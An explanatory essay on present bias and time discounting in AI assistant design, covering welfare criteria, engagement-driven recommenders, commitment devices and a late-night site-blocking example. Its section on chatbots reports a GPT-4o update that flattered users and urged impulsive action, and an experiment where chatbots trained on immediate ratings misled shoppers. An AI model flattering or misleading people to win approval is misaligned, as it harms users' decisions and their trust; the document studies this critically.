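An assistant can learn more by observing someone in several settings. If the benefits of exercise took two periods to arrive, the health-minded woman would value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6, which is 6 worse than going home. The guilty woman would still prefer going home by only 1, so she would go to the gym more often than the health-minded woman. This comparison works only if nothing else about the gym changes, and a slower training programme might also be more boring.

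Stated plans can separate present bias from general impatience, much as advance choices did in the work experiments. On Sunday, a β-δ discounter plans to go on Tuesday if the benefits multiplied by δ exceed the effort. On Tuesday, she goes only if the benefits multiplied by βδ exceed the effort. If she plans to go and then doesn't, β must be below 1, whatever her utilities are.

A sincere plan to go would also rule out the possibility that the woman is like the guilty one in the example, who prefers going home however far ahead she decides. But she may have had an exhausting Tuesday, or told the assistant on Sunday what she thought it wanted to hear. So a single broken plan is weak evidence, and a repeated pattern is stronger.

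Commitments are harder to fake because the person must give something up or risk losing it. Beth's detour is one example, and a deposit that she loses if she misses a session would be another. Abbring and colleagues consider a person's willingness to restrict her own later choices a promising source of evidence, though they knew of no study that had formally used it to estimate β and δ in such models. The assistant can infer little from the absence of a commitment, since a naive person sees no need for one and a sophisticated person may not find one worthwhile.

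The assistant can also ask the person questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations, directs the person's attention to parts of the task that they left unclear, and then collects more demonstrations. The method assumes that the person's attention differs between the two sets of demonstrations while her reward stays the same. The paper isn't about discounting, but an assistant could use the same approach for gym visits by asking, "Would you still want to go if you didn't feel guilty about staying home?"

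The answers need interpreting too. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because researchers can't treat someone's description of her own rewards as correct without assuming which biases affected it. The money experiments showed how much a difficult question can distort an answer. An assistant should ask about concrete situations and check the answers against what the person later does. Until it can tell the explanations apart, it should not act as though one were certain. Cancelling the membership would be a serious mistake if she had only given in on Tuesday, while asking her on Sunday about the coming week takes little effort.

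## Is present bias a mistake or part of what people value?

If present bias is a mistake, an AI should ignore it when judging what is good for someone, but if people really value the present more, ignoring it would overrule them. Economists disagree about which is right, and observing more of a person's choices can't settle the question, because those choices conflict with each other.

Suppose filling in a dull form would lower a woman's well-being by 10 units today and raise it by 13 tomorrow. She is a β-δ discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The units measure well-being because discounting applies to when people experience things. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) emphasise in *Present Bias* that this may not be when money changes hands.

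| When she judges | Calculation | Value of filling in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 0.7 × (−10 + 13) | +2.1 |
| Today | −10 + 0.7 × 13 | −0.9 |
| Tomorrow | The effort is over | +13 |
| With β removed | −10 + 13 | +3 |

She planned yesterday to fill in the form and refuses today, although she has learned nothing new about it.

### Removing the bias

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin judge such choices from an imaginary period before the first decision, a standard economists call the long-run criterion. In that period the woman has nothing to do and gives all later periods equal weight. (If δ were below 1, she would still discount at a constant rate.) With equal weights, the form is worth +3, so she should fill it in.

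Earlier work often used a Pareto test, which treats the person at each date as a separate self and ranks one plan above another only if no self objects. Yesterday's self and tomorrow's self favour the form but today's self objects, so the test doesn't rank the two options. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider it too strict, since a single self can block a plan that nearly all the others prefer.

The two tests agree more often when the choice recurs. If the woman faces a form like this on two consecutive days, filling in both is worth −10 + 0.7 × (3 + 13) = +1.2 to her on the first day. Her later selves also prefer filling in both to filling in neither, so filling in both passes the Pareto test. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that economists will eventually accept the long-run criterion as the best single standard, partly because the two approaches often reach the same conclusions.

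A designer who accepts the criterion would set β to 1 in the AI's objective but keep it at 0.7 in the AI's model of the woman. If the model also used 1, the AI would mispredict what she does.

The designer should estimate δ from choices between future dates, because fitting a constant rate to immediate choices gives absurd results. Without β, the woman's refusal would imply a daily discount factor below 0.77, so she would give an outcome a month away less than a thousandth of the weight she gives the same outcome today.

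### Ranking only what her choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid deciding which self is right by calling one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The woman would have committed herself to the form yesterday but refuses it today, so neither option is better by this standard.

If filling in the form brought her a benefit of 15 tomorrow, she would choose to do it on either day, because 0.7 × 15 is 10.5, which is more than 10. When her only options are filling in the form and skipping it, the criterion ranks filling it in higher if the benefit is above about 14.3, and skipping it higher if the benefit is below 10. It gives no ranking for benefits between those values.

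The criterion leaves much more unranked when delays are longer. Suppose the woman can have a reward of 100 in ten days or a smaller reward now. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, for a sophisticated β-δ discounter, the later reward is unambiguously better only if it is still worth more after being multiplied by βδ once for each day of delay. Here 100 × 0.7¹⁰ is 2.8, so the criterion can't rank the 100 above an immediate 3, because a series of temptations could lead her from the 100 to the 3. On day nine she would take 70 immediately over 100 the next day. If she foresaw this on day eight, she would take 49, and so on back to the start. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that when periods are short, their criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement.

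They suggest narrowing the gap by disregarding choices in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right don't want to be hit. We could disregard an apparent present bias for the same reason if it comes from trouble with arithmetic. But the woman understands what the form involves, so this gives no reason to disregard her refusal.

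Another refinement counts only choices that settle the whole plan at one moment. If she can shift consumption smoothly between all periods, this favours the plan that looks best at the first moment. It doesn't resolve the case of the form, because yesterday's commitment and today's refusal would each be a single choice. Her first self is also present-biased. Rasmusen (2012) notes that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi's model of smoking taxes maximises the utility of a smoker's first self. An AI that deferred to the first self would favour the form if it began its calculation yesterday and oppose it if it began today.

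Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is hard to use as a reward function because it leaves some outcomes unranked, and a reward function ranks every outcome by giving it a number. The designer would have to add a rule for the unranked cases, such as asking the woman or leaving things as they are.

### Temptation as a cost

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer describe a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Her ranking of menus is consistent, but she may prefer a menu with fewer options. The value of a menu A is:

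U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y can be any option on the menu, u is an option's value when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting option, the difference in v is the utility she loses by resisting.

Let the form have u = 3 and v = 0, and let skipping it have u = 0 and v = 3.9. She then prefers skipping by 0.9, as before. If the form is the only option, the menu is worth 3. If she can also skip it, she does, and the menu is worth 3.9 − 3.9 = 0. She would therefore sacrifice as much as 3 units beforehand to remove the option of skipping.

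If she forced herself to fill in the form while she could still skip it, the result would be worth 3 − 3.9 = −0.9, compared with +3 without the temptation. An AI that nagged her until she gave in would therefore make her worse off, even though the result would be a gain of 3 by the long-run criterion.

This model also makes different predictions from the β-δ model. If skipping had a temptation value of only 2, she would fill in the form, and the menu would be worth 1. She would still pay up to 2 to remove the option of skipping, even though she wasn't going to take it. A sophisticated β-δ discounter would pay nothing, because she would fill in the form either way.

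A designer who accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's model should include the disutility of resisting temptation in the AI's objective. The AI would then have to learn how a person ranks menus, because choices from a menu depend only on the sum of commitment utility u and temptation utility v.

### Is there a patient person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there is any true preference to recover. They criticise "preference purification", the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for working out what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned without error. They argue that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

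Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised policies that "nudge" people towards better choices, define bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues ask readers to imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of these but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to pick cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. Better reasoning wouldn't obviously stop the display from affecting SuperReasoner's choice too, because wanting a cake when you see it needn't involve an error.

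A woman with SuperReasoner's memory and intelligence could likewise calculate that the form is worth −0.9 to her now and skip it. Giving her "complete self-control" as well would change this only if self-control means following yesterday's plan, and defining it that way assumes that yesterday's self was right.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying one supplier more for the same energy another sells for less, because those options can be ranked objectively. They see no such ranking for an apple and a chocolate bar. Supporters of the long-run criterion treat the form like the energy bill, since 13 is more than 10. This assumes that well-being counts equally on different days, which is an ethical claim we can't establish from her choices.

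Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique of what many recent approaches have in common. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences would then be those that meet a standard of coherence, with no need to find an inner agent who holds them. But the woman could become coherent either by filling in the form or by giving up the plan, so coherence alone doesn't favour her patient self.

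Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within*, their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Hausman thinks that satisfying preferences doesn't constitute well-being, and that preferences are at best evidence of it. An AI designer who agreed with him would try to estimate how the woman's life would go with and without the form. A designer persuaded by Infante and colleagues would not claim that setting β to 1 reveals what she really wants.

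### Why should the planner decide?

Yesterday's self doesn't have to do the work. She may judge it more fairly, because the effort and the benefit are both still in the future and she weighs them equally. But she may also be less well informed, because she isn't experiencing the tedium.

The β-δ formula is compatible with present bias being either a mistake or part of what people value. Giving the future a weight of 0.7 and the present a weight of 1 leads to the same choices as giving the future a weight of 1 and the present a weight of 1.43. The first description suggests that a person neglects tomorrow, and the second that she feels today's effort more fully than she could in advance.

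Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which self should decide doesn't help. She would have to answer before the day of the form, when the effort is still distant, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at that distance. Counting how often she holds each view doesn't settle it either. If every date counts equally, the planner's patient view prevails, because she holds it about today's form on every earlier date. But counting only the decisions that people actually face might favour the short-term view.

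Plans made in advance can also be biased. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. If the woman plans her diet at different times of day, her plans may conflict with each other.

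Even a supporter of the long-run criterion should sometimes side with today's self. If the woman has a headache and the burden of filling in the form rises to 14, the form has a net value of −1 with β removed. An AI that followed the long-run criterion would then be making a mistake by that criterion if it enforced yesterday's plan.

A planner can also be too severe. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a student with β = 0.5 must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and she misses the sport on television on the day she writes it.

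| Day | Benefit of the paper | Cost | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

Saturday is the best day to write the paper. But on Saturday, writing immediately will be worth 0.5 × 18 − 8 = 1 to her, and waiting until Sunday will be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she will put it off. She foresees this on Friday, when writing immediately is worth 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday is worth only 2.5, so she writes the paper a day too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol". In another of their examples, a person incurs a cost of 1 for no reward on the first day to avoid a temptation on the second, even though waiting until the third would have given her a reward of 1 at no cost.

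Knowing about the bias can also hurt people. Suppose a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a day for 30 days, and the person has β = 0.9. A naive person plans to wait until the last day but gives in on day 29, when the reward is 14.4. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in on day 29, so waiting on day 28 is not quite worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so she takes the reward of 1 on day 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking such extreme results too literally, since a little uncertainty might change them. Still, an AI that only told people about their present bias could make some of them worse off.

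### Do people side with their patient selves?

If people regard present bias as a mistake, they should be willing to restrict their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with 710 clients of a bank in the Philippines. They offered an account that paid no extra interest and locked up savings until the client reached a date or balance they had chosen. About 28 percent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown much more among clients offered the account than in a control group.

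In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a deposit account in which they would lose their deposits unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed up, but the offer raised smokers' pass rate by 3 percentage points.

So some people bind themselves, and some benefit. Most refused both offers, perhaps because they endorsed their impatience, but they could just as well have been naive about it or worried about needing the money.

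Accepting a commitment is also weaker evidence than it seems. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people may commit themselves for reasons other than present bias, such as the pleasure of looking forward to something. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be rationing herself, or may wrongly expect each time to want only a little. And people may choose an account that limits withdrawals because it pays better returns.

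A field experiment suggests that many commitments are themselves mistakes. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income bank clients in the Philippines an account in which they chose their own regular deposits and their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose, but 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. One explanation is that they chose penalties too small to overcome their present bias.

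In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and four colleagues offered commitment contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalised them for going too rarely, and they exercised more. But about half of them also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often, and it is hard to see how one self-control problem could justify both. Accepting a contract was only weakly related to measured present bias, and informing people about their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts made participants worse off on average.

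A request for restrictions therefore doesn't prove what someone values. An AI could first check whether the penalty for breaking the restriction is large enough to change what the person does, and whether they would also accept the opposite restriction.

### Writing an objective under disagreement

O'Donoghue and Rabin advise economists to state their welfare assumptions and check whether their conclusions hold under others. An AI designer can do the same. For a task that costs 10 today, the long-run criterion and the preferences of today's self lead to the same choice whenever tomorrow's benefit is below 10 or above 14.3, so the designer doesn't need to choose between them. The designer does need to choose for the form, because its benefit of 13 falls between those values.

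A designer who can't decide between the views might set β in the objective to 0.85, halfway between the woman's β and 1. The form would then be worth −10 + 11.05 = +1.05, so the AI would recommend it. But an AI that applied this β afresh each day would itself be present-biased. If a task cost 10 and brought between 10 and 11.8 the next day, the AI would recommend it in advance but advise against it when the day came.

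## What should an AI do when a user's impulse and plan conflict?

An AI that learns from what people click on or approve of in the moment can favour their impulses, although nobody chose that as its goal. Developers can partly correct this by collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences. When a user's request contradicts her earlier plan, an assistant will probably do best by applying restrictions that she chose herself and can lift after a short wait.

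### How a well-meaning recommender can fail its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users. The platform can't observe how much they benefit, so it measures engagement, meaning how long they stay, and assumes that people stay longer when they benefit more.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. After that, the user moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to the impulsive self, and otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to leave. Present bias is one of several possible causes of conflict between the two selves. Kleinberg and colleagues measure welfare by the forward-looking self's preferences, which takes a side in the dispute over which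 self counts.

Let v be the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self is p. On average she views 1/(1 − q) items while interested, and her impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). If she opens the app, the averages are:

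items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. In the table, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and only p varies.

| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
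| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform makes its content steadily more compelling, sessions will double in length until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's compellingness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

Better content also lengthens sessions. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.95, the user again views 20 items, but her net benefit is 20. The platform can't distinguish this session from the 20-item session in the table by length alone.

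The AI also shouldn't remove everything that appeals to the impulsive self, because compelling items are often more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + 0.4p. The net benefit then peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. Engagement peaks at about 24 items when p is 0.93, where the net benefit is zero. Engagement is a useful guide to benefit up to a point, but session length doesn't show where that point is.

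A platform doesn't have to be greedy to make this mistake. A browser plug-in that re-ranked posts for the user's own good would make it too if it learned only from her activity. Platforms may also have worse motives. In March 2026, a decision in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, according to the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026).

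The model may understate the harm because it assumes that the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth to her. A user who underestimated how impulsive she would be could keep returning to a platform that made her worse off.

### How much social media use is unwanted

In an earlier study, *Digital Addiction*, the same three economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of this use, or 48 minutes a day.

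The estimate is based on a tool that let a randomly chosen group set optional daily time limits for each app. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues assumed that this reduction was the whole immediate effect of removing self-control problems. That assumption is cautious because people may not have set limits strict enough to remove those problems.

Another treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended. Using social media less now therefore reduces the desire for it later. When the researchers included this habit effect in their model, their estimate rose from 22 minutes to 48.

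Participants varied widely around the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. When asked directly, about 40 percent said they wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42 percent wanted no change. A recommender that treats every minute as equally wanted will be much less accurate for people who want to cut back than for those who want no change.

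The participants were volunteers, and the experiment ran in 2020, early in the pandemic and before much of the growth in short videos. The 48-minute estimate also depends on modelling assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. Reducing use had only modest effects on well-being. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero.

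### Chatbots and immediate approval

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on users' ratings. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It completed the release on April 25, saw by Sunday, April 27, that something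 was wrong, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The trial before the release had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied heavily on what people liked at the time.

This doesn't prove that the users were present-biased. A user may approve of flattery because she believes it, and OpenAI's accounts don't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

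### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make ratings reflect an answer's likely consequences by showing raters what might happen next. They compared this method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters judge an answer immediately.

In one task, a simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot whether any of three televisions has 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. After the conversation, the customer decides whether to buy a television. A language model then simulates the outcome by revealing, for example, that the television lacks 8K resolution. The rater says which of two conversations was better only after the outcome is revealed.

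The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. A chatbot that is rated immediately can improve its score by making the customer too optimistic. When the customer sees a simulated outcome before rating, a false claim about the television can't improve that outcome, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues used a language model as the rater during training. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. They then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 people, each with a product requirement to meet. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price.

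| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

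The experiment shows that hindsight helps when people have false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about present bias, because a customer who wants an 8K television isn't weighing today against tomorrow. Hindsight could also introduce the opposite bias. Suppose an assistant persuades someone to do a task that lowers her well-being by 20 units today and raises it by 13 tomorrow. If she rates the advice tomorrow, when the effort is over, she may give too much weight to the gain. Raters should therefore see the burdens of following advice as well as the results.

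A designer who uses hindsight still has to choose a discount factor. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as a discounted sum of her rewards over time, with a constant discount factor γ. A rater can't learn what γ should be from seeing the outcome of a purchase.

### An assistant that nudges

Some assistants try to change what people do. Moore and colleagues study an app that encourages someone to do her physical therapy. She gets a reward of 1 for reaching this goal, or a smaller reward r if she settles for a nearer distraction such as television. At each step, the app can send a reminder that makes her more patient for that step, perhaps by mentioning that therapy will let her return to a favourite sport. She won't reach the goal if the app skips a reminder she needs, but unnecessary reminders annoy her.

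The person discounts hyperbolically, but an app can plan much more easily if it models her with a constant discount factor. Moore and colleagues therefore ask which factor would ensure that the app never misses a necessary reminder.

Suppose the distraction is t periods away and the goal is a further n periods away. She chooses the distraction if r/(1 + kt) is at least 1/(1 + k(t + n)), which means:

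r ≥ (1 + kt) / (1 + k(t + n))

An app that models her with a constant γ expects her to choose the distraction if r ≥ γⁿ. To catch every case in which she would do so, γⁿ must be no larger than the right-hand side of the condition above. The strictest case is t = 0 and n = 1, when the distraction is immediate and the goal one period away. This gives:

γ = 1/(1 + k)

The formula applies the drop in weight over the first period, where a hyperbola is steepest, to every later period. The app therefore never overestimates her patience when she compares the two rewards.

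For example, let k = 1, so that γ = 0.5, and let therapy pay off in two periods. She values it at 1/3, but the app estimates that she values it at 1/4. If television is worth 0.4, she would choose it, and the app correctly sends a reminder. If television is worth 0.3, the app sends an unnecessary reminder, because she would have done her therapy anyway.

A larger γ would cause fewer unnecessary reminders, but 1/(1 + k) is the largest value that is safe at every distance. A common alternative, e^(−k), is also safe but would be 0.37 here. The app would then send unnecessary reminders whenever television was worth between 0.14 and 0.33, instead of between 0.25 and 0.33.

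The proof assumes that people act predictably and that working towards the goal is not itself unpleasant. The app must also assume that reminders are as effective as possible. Otherwise, it might withhold a reminder that it predicts will fail.

Moore and colleagues then relaxed some of these assumptions and had the app learn from experience where each of the person's actions led. They tested it in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. The app with the constant factor did better than one that modelled the person as a hyperbolic discounter and used her true k. The hyperbolic model predicted her valuations more accurately overall, but its occasional errors caused the app to miss more necessary reminders. When the app was given the outcome of each action, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app with perfect information, so the researchers attribute its poor results to errors in what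 the app had learned. The constant factor made the app more cautious, which protected it from some of those errors.

The comparison may also favour the apps with a constant discount factor because they assumed that reminders had the greatest possible effect, while the hyperbolic app used their true effect. Some of the advantage could come from sending reminders more readily. Sending one at every step did badly, though, because it was unnecessary 80 percent of the time.

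This study used only simulated people and left out preference reversals, so the result may not hold for someone who makes a plan and then abandons it. The app also needs an estimate of k. Moore and colleagues suggest getting it from a questionnaire, so someone who found the questions difficult might get more reminders than she needed.

The designer has also decided in advance that therapy is the right choice. The app gains 1 when the person reaches the goal and loses 1 when she reaches the distraction, even if she has good reasons to watch television that evening.

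### Four responses to a late-night request

Suppose a user asks her assistant on Sunday to block video sites after 11 p.m. on weekdays. On Tuesday at 11:30 p.m., she asks it to unblock them. The video she wants to watch would add 8 units to her well-being now, and the lost sleep would take away 10 tomorrow. She is a β-δ discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

| When she judges | One more video | Her sister's wedding |
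|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4 | 0.7 × (20 − 10) = +7 |
| Tuesday at 11:30 | 8 − 0.7 × 10 = +1 | 20 − 0.7 × 10 = +13 |

The last column shows what would happen if the video were a live broadcast of her sister's wedding in another time zone, worth 20 to her.

If the assistant grants every request to unblock the sites, she gets to watch the wedding, but she also watches the other video. Sunday's instruction is then useless, because she gave it expecting to make such requests. If the assistant holds her to the plan, she doesn't watch the other video, but she also misses the wedding, for which she would have made an exception on Sunday if she had thought of it.

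Asking her whether she really wants to unblock the sites may not help, because she would answer yes in both cases. Asking what has changed is more useful, although she might invent a reason. The assistant could also have asked her on Sunday, when she faced no immediate temptation, which exceptions she wanted. But it can't foresee every exception, and a user who has to answer many questions may stop using the block.

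A delay can separate the video from the wedding. Suppose the assistant agrees to unblock the sites, but only after 20 minutes. If the wait is long enough that she no longer treats the video as immediate, she values it as she did on Sunday, at −1.4, and goes to bed. She still values the wedding at +7, so she waits the 20 minutes. Neither she nor the assistant has to prove whether her plan or her impulse is right. She should also be able to lift the block immediately in an emergency.

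Allcott and colleagues tested time limits that users could change, with changes taking effect the next day. Participants who reached a limit could "snooze" it for more time after a delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on their group, though one group couldn't snooze at all. Participants could also opt out of the limits permanently, but only about 4 percent did. About 78 percent set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

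The gym experiment showed that people sometimes accept commitments that don't suit them. Allcott and colleagues think this is less of a concern in their study, because participants kept their limits for weeks and those who used them more also showed other signs of self-control problems. But the surveys had helped people choose limits that matched their goals, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Their main analysis also combined the groups with different delays, so it doesn't show how long the wait should be. In the Kenyan experiment, a delay of a few hours removed nearly all present bias over money, but 20 minutes may not be enough for a tempting video.

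### Loyalty, care and paternalism

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* models an assistant's duties on those of a fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, who must act with loyalty and care towards the person who relies on them. The law imposes these duties partly because the fiduciary has more knowledge and power, and partly because no contract can cover every situation. On one economic account, the duties are the terms both sides would have agreed to if they could have negotiated everything in advance.

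This helps with the block on video sites. The user never mentioned weddings on Sunday, but she would have made an exception for her sister's if the assistant had raised it. An assistant with a duty of care shouldn't treat her silence as a refusal.

The duty of loyalty limits whose interests the assistant may serve. An operator that earns money from video advertisements has a reason to unblock the sites whether or not doing so helps the user. Legal scholars have proposed that AI assistants avoid such conflicts of interest, have transparent objectives and ask users for adequate input. Consent alone gives weak protection, because a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices so that people agree without understanding them. For AI assistants, these duties are still mostly proposals.

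However, a fiduciary duty to serve the user's best interests doesn't settle the conflict, because she sees those interests differently on Sunday and Tuesday. The imagined negotiation has the same problem, since she would ask for different terms at 11:30 on Tuesday than on Sunday.

Critics can object that assistants that override a user's request are paternalistic. An adult is entitled to stay up late, and a designer who overrides her request replaces her idea of a good life with his own. He may also be wrong about her, since her choices often fit several explanations. A company could describe a restriction as protection when it mainly benefits the company. A mistake in a widely used assistant would also affect millions of people at once.

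One reply is that leaving the system alone isn't neutral, because a recommender that maximises engagement already influences what people do, often in favour of their impulses. Another is that the user chose the block herself. Allcott and colleagues argue that interventions should help people follow their own long-run preferences while preserving their agency and as much flexibility as possible. A block that the user requested and can lift after 20 minutes comes close to this.

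The reply is much weaker when the user hasn't asked for help. A limit imposed on everyone in the social media experiment would have restricted many people who were content with their phone use. Similarly, the therapy app's reminders are easy to defend if the patient chose the goal and can turn them off, but a designer who chose the goal for her would need a justification other than her present bias.

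## Should well-being count for less because it comes later?

A designer who removes present bias by setting β to 1 still has to choose a constant discount rate, which could be zero. If the objective measures well-being, that rate is ρ, the rate of pure time preference. Most moral philosophers think ρ should be zero, while some economists use 1 percent a year or more.

The arguments depend on whose well-being comes later. A savings assistant that lets a woman spend more at thirty and less at seventy trades one part of her life against another. A water authority that avoids a shortage now by causing one in 2100 helps some people and harms others.

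### Within one life

Temporal neutrality is the view that equal amounts of well-being in a person's life matter equally, whenever they come. Henry Sidgwick defended it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), holding that one moment coming before another is no reason to care more about either. A temporally neutral person can still prefer a guaranteed pleasure today to an uncertain one next year, but only because of the uncertainty.

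In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) examines the usual argument that a rational person shouldn't care whether a pain comes sooner or later. According to this argument, a rational person's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, which give her no reason to prefer one thing to another, and timing seems to be such a difference. Podgorski compares near bias, the preference for having good things soon, with the attitude of Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days.

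A follower of David Hume can reply that basic preferences don't need reasons, so someone who wants her pleasures soon makes no mistake as long as she has no false beliefs about them. But by the same reasoning, Garfield makes no mistake either. Anyone who thinks his preference is irrational needs a different defence of near bias.

The answer also depends on what well-being is. If it consists in getting what you want, an early holiday is better for someone who wants it early, and a pain on Tuesday is better for someone who would rather have it then. If it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, the date of an experience makes no difference to how good or bad it is. An AI designer who measures well-being by satisfied preferences may therefore already have included some time preference in the measure.

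Consistency doesn't settle whether later well-being should count for less, because agents that discount at any constant rate keep to their plans. Sidgwick also admits a difficulty for his own view. We can ask an egoist why he should sacrifice his pleasure for someone else's, but if a self is only a series of connected experiences, as Hume thought, we can equally ask why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one of his own in the future.

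### Is your future self a little like someone else?

Derek Parfit developed this thought in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that people have special reason to care about their own futures partly because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions later carried out, and lasting beliefs and character traits. A woman of thirty usually has more of these connections with herself at thirty-one than at seventy. Parfit concluded that she can rationally care less about the older self. The discount applies to weaker connections, which usually, but not always, come with the passage of time.

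The philosopher Jeff McMahan supports this idea with a thought experiment. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but you would lose all your memories and your character would change completely. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that taking the treatment is rational, because they care less about a future self with so little connection to them.

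Podgorski doubts that most people would refuse the treatment, and suggests that those who would may want to continue their current projects and relationships for five more years. Wanting to finish a novel, for example, is different from caring less about the pleasures of a future self who has forgotten it.

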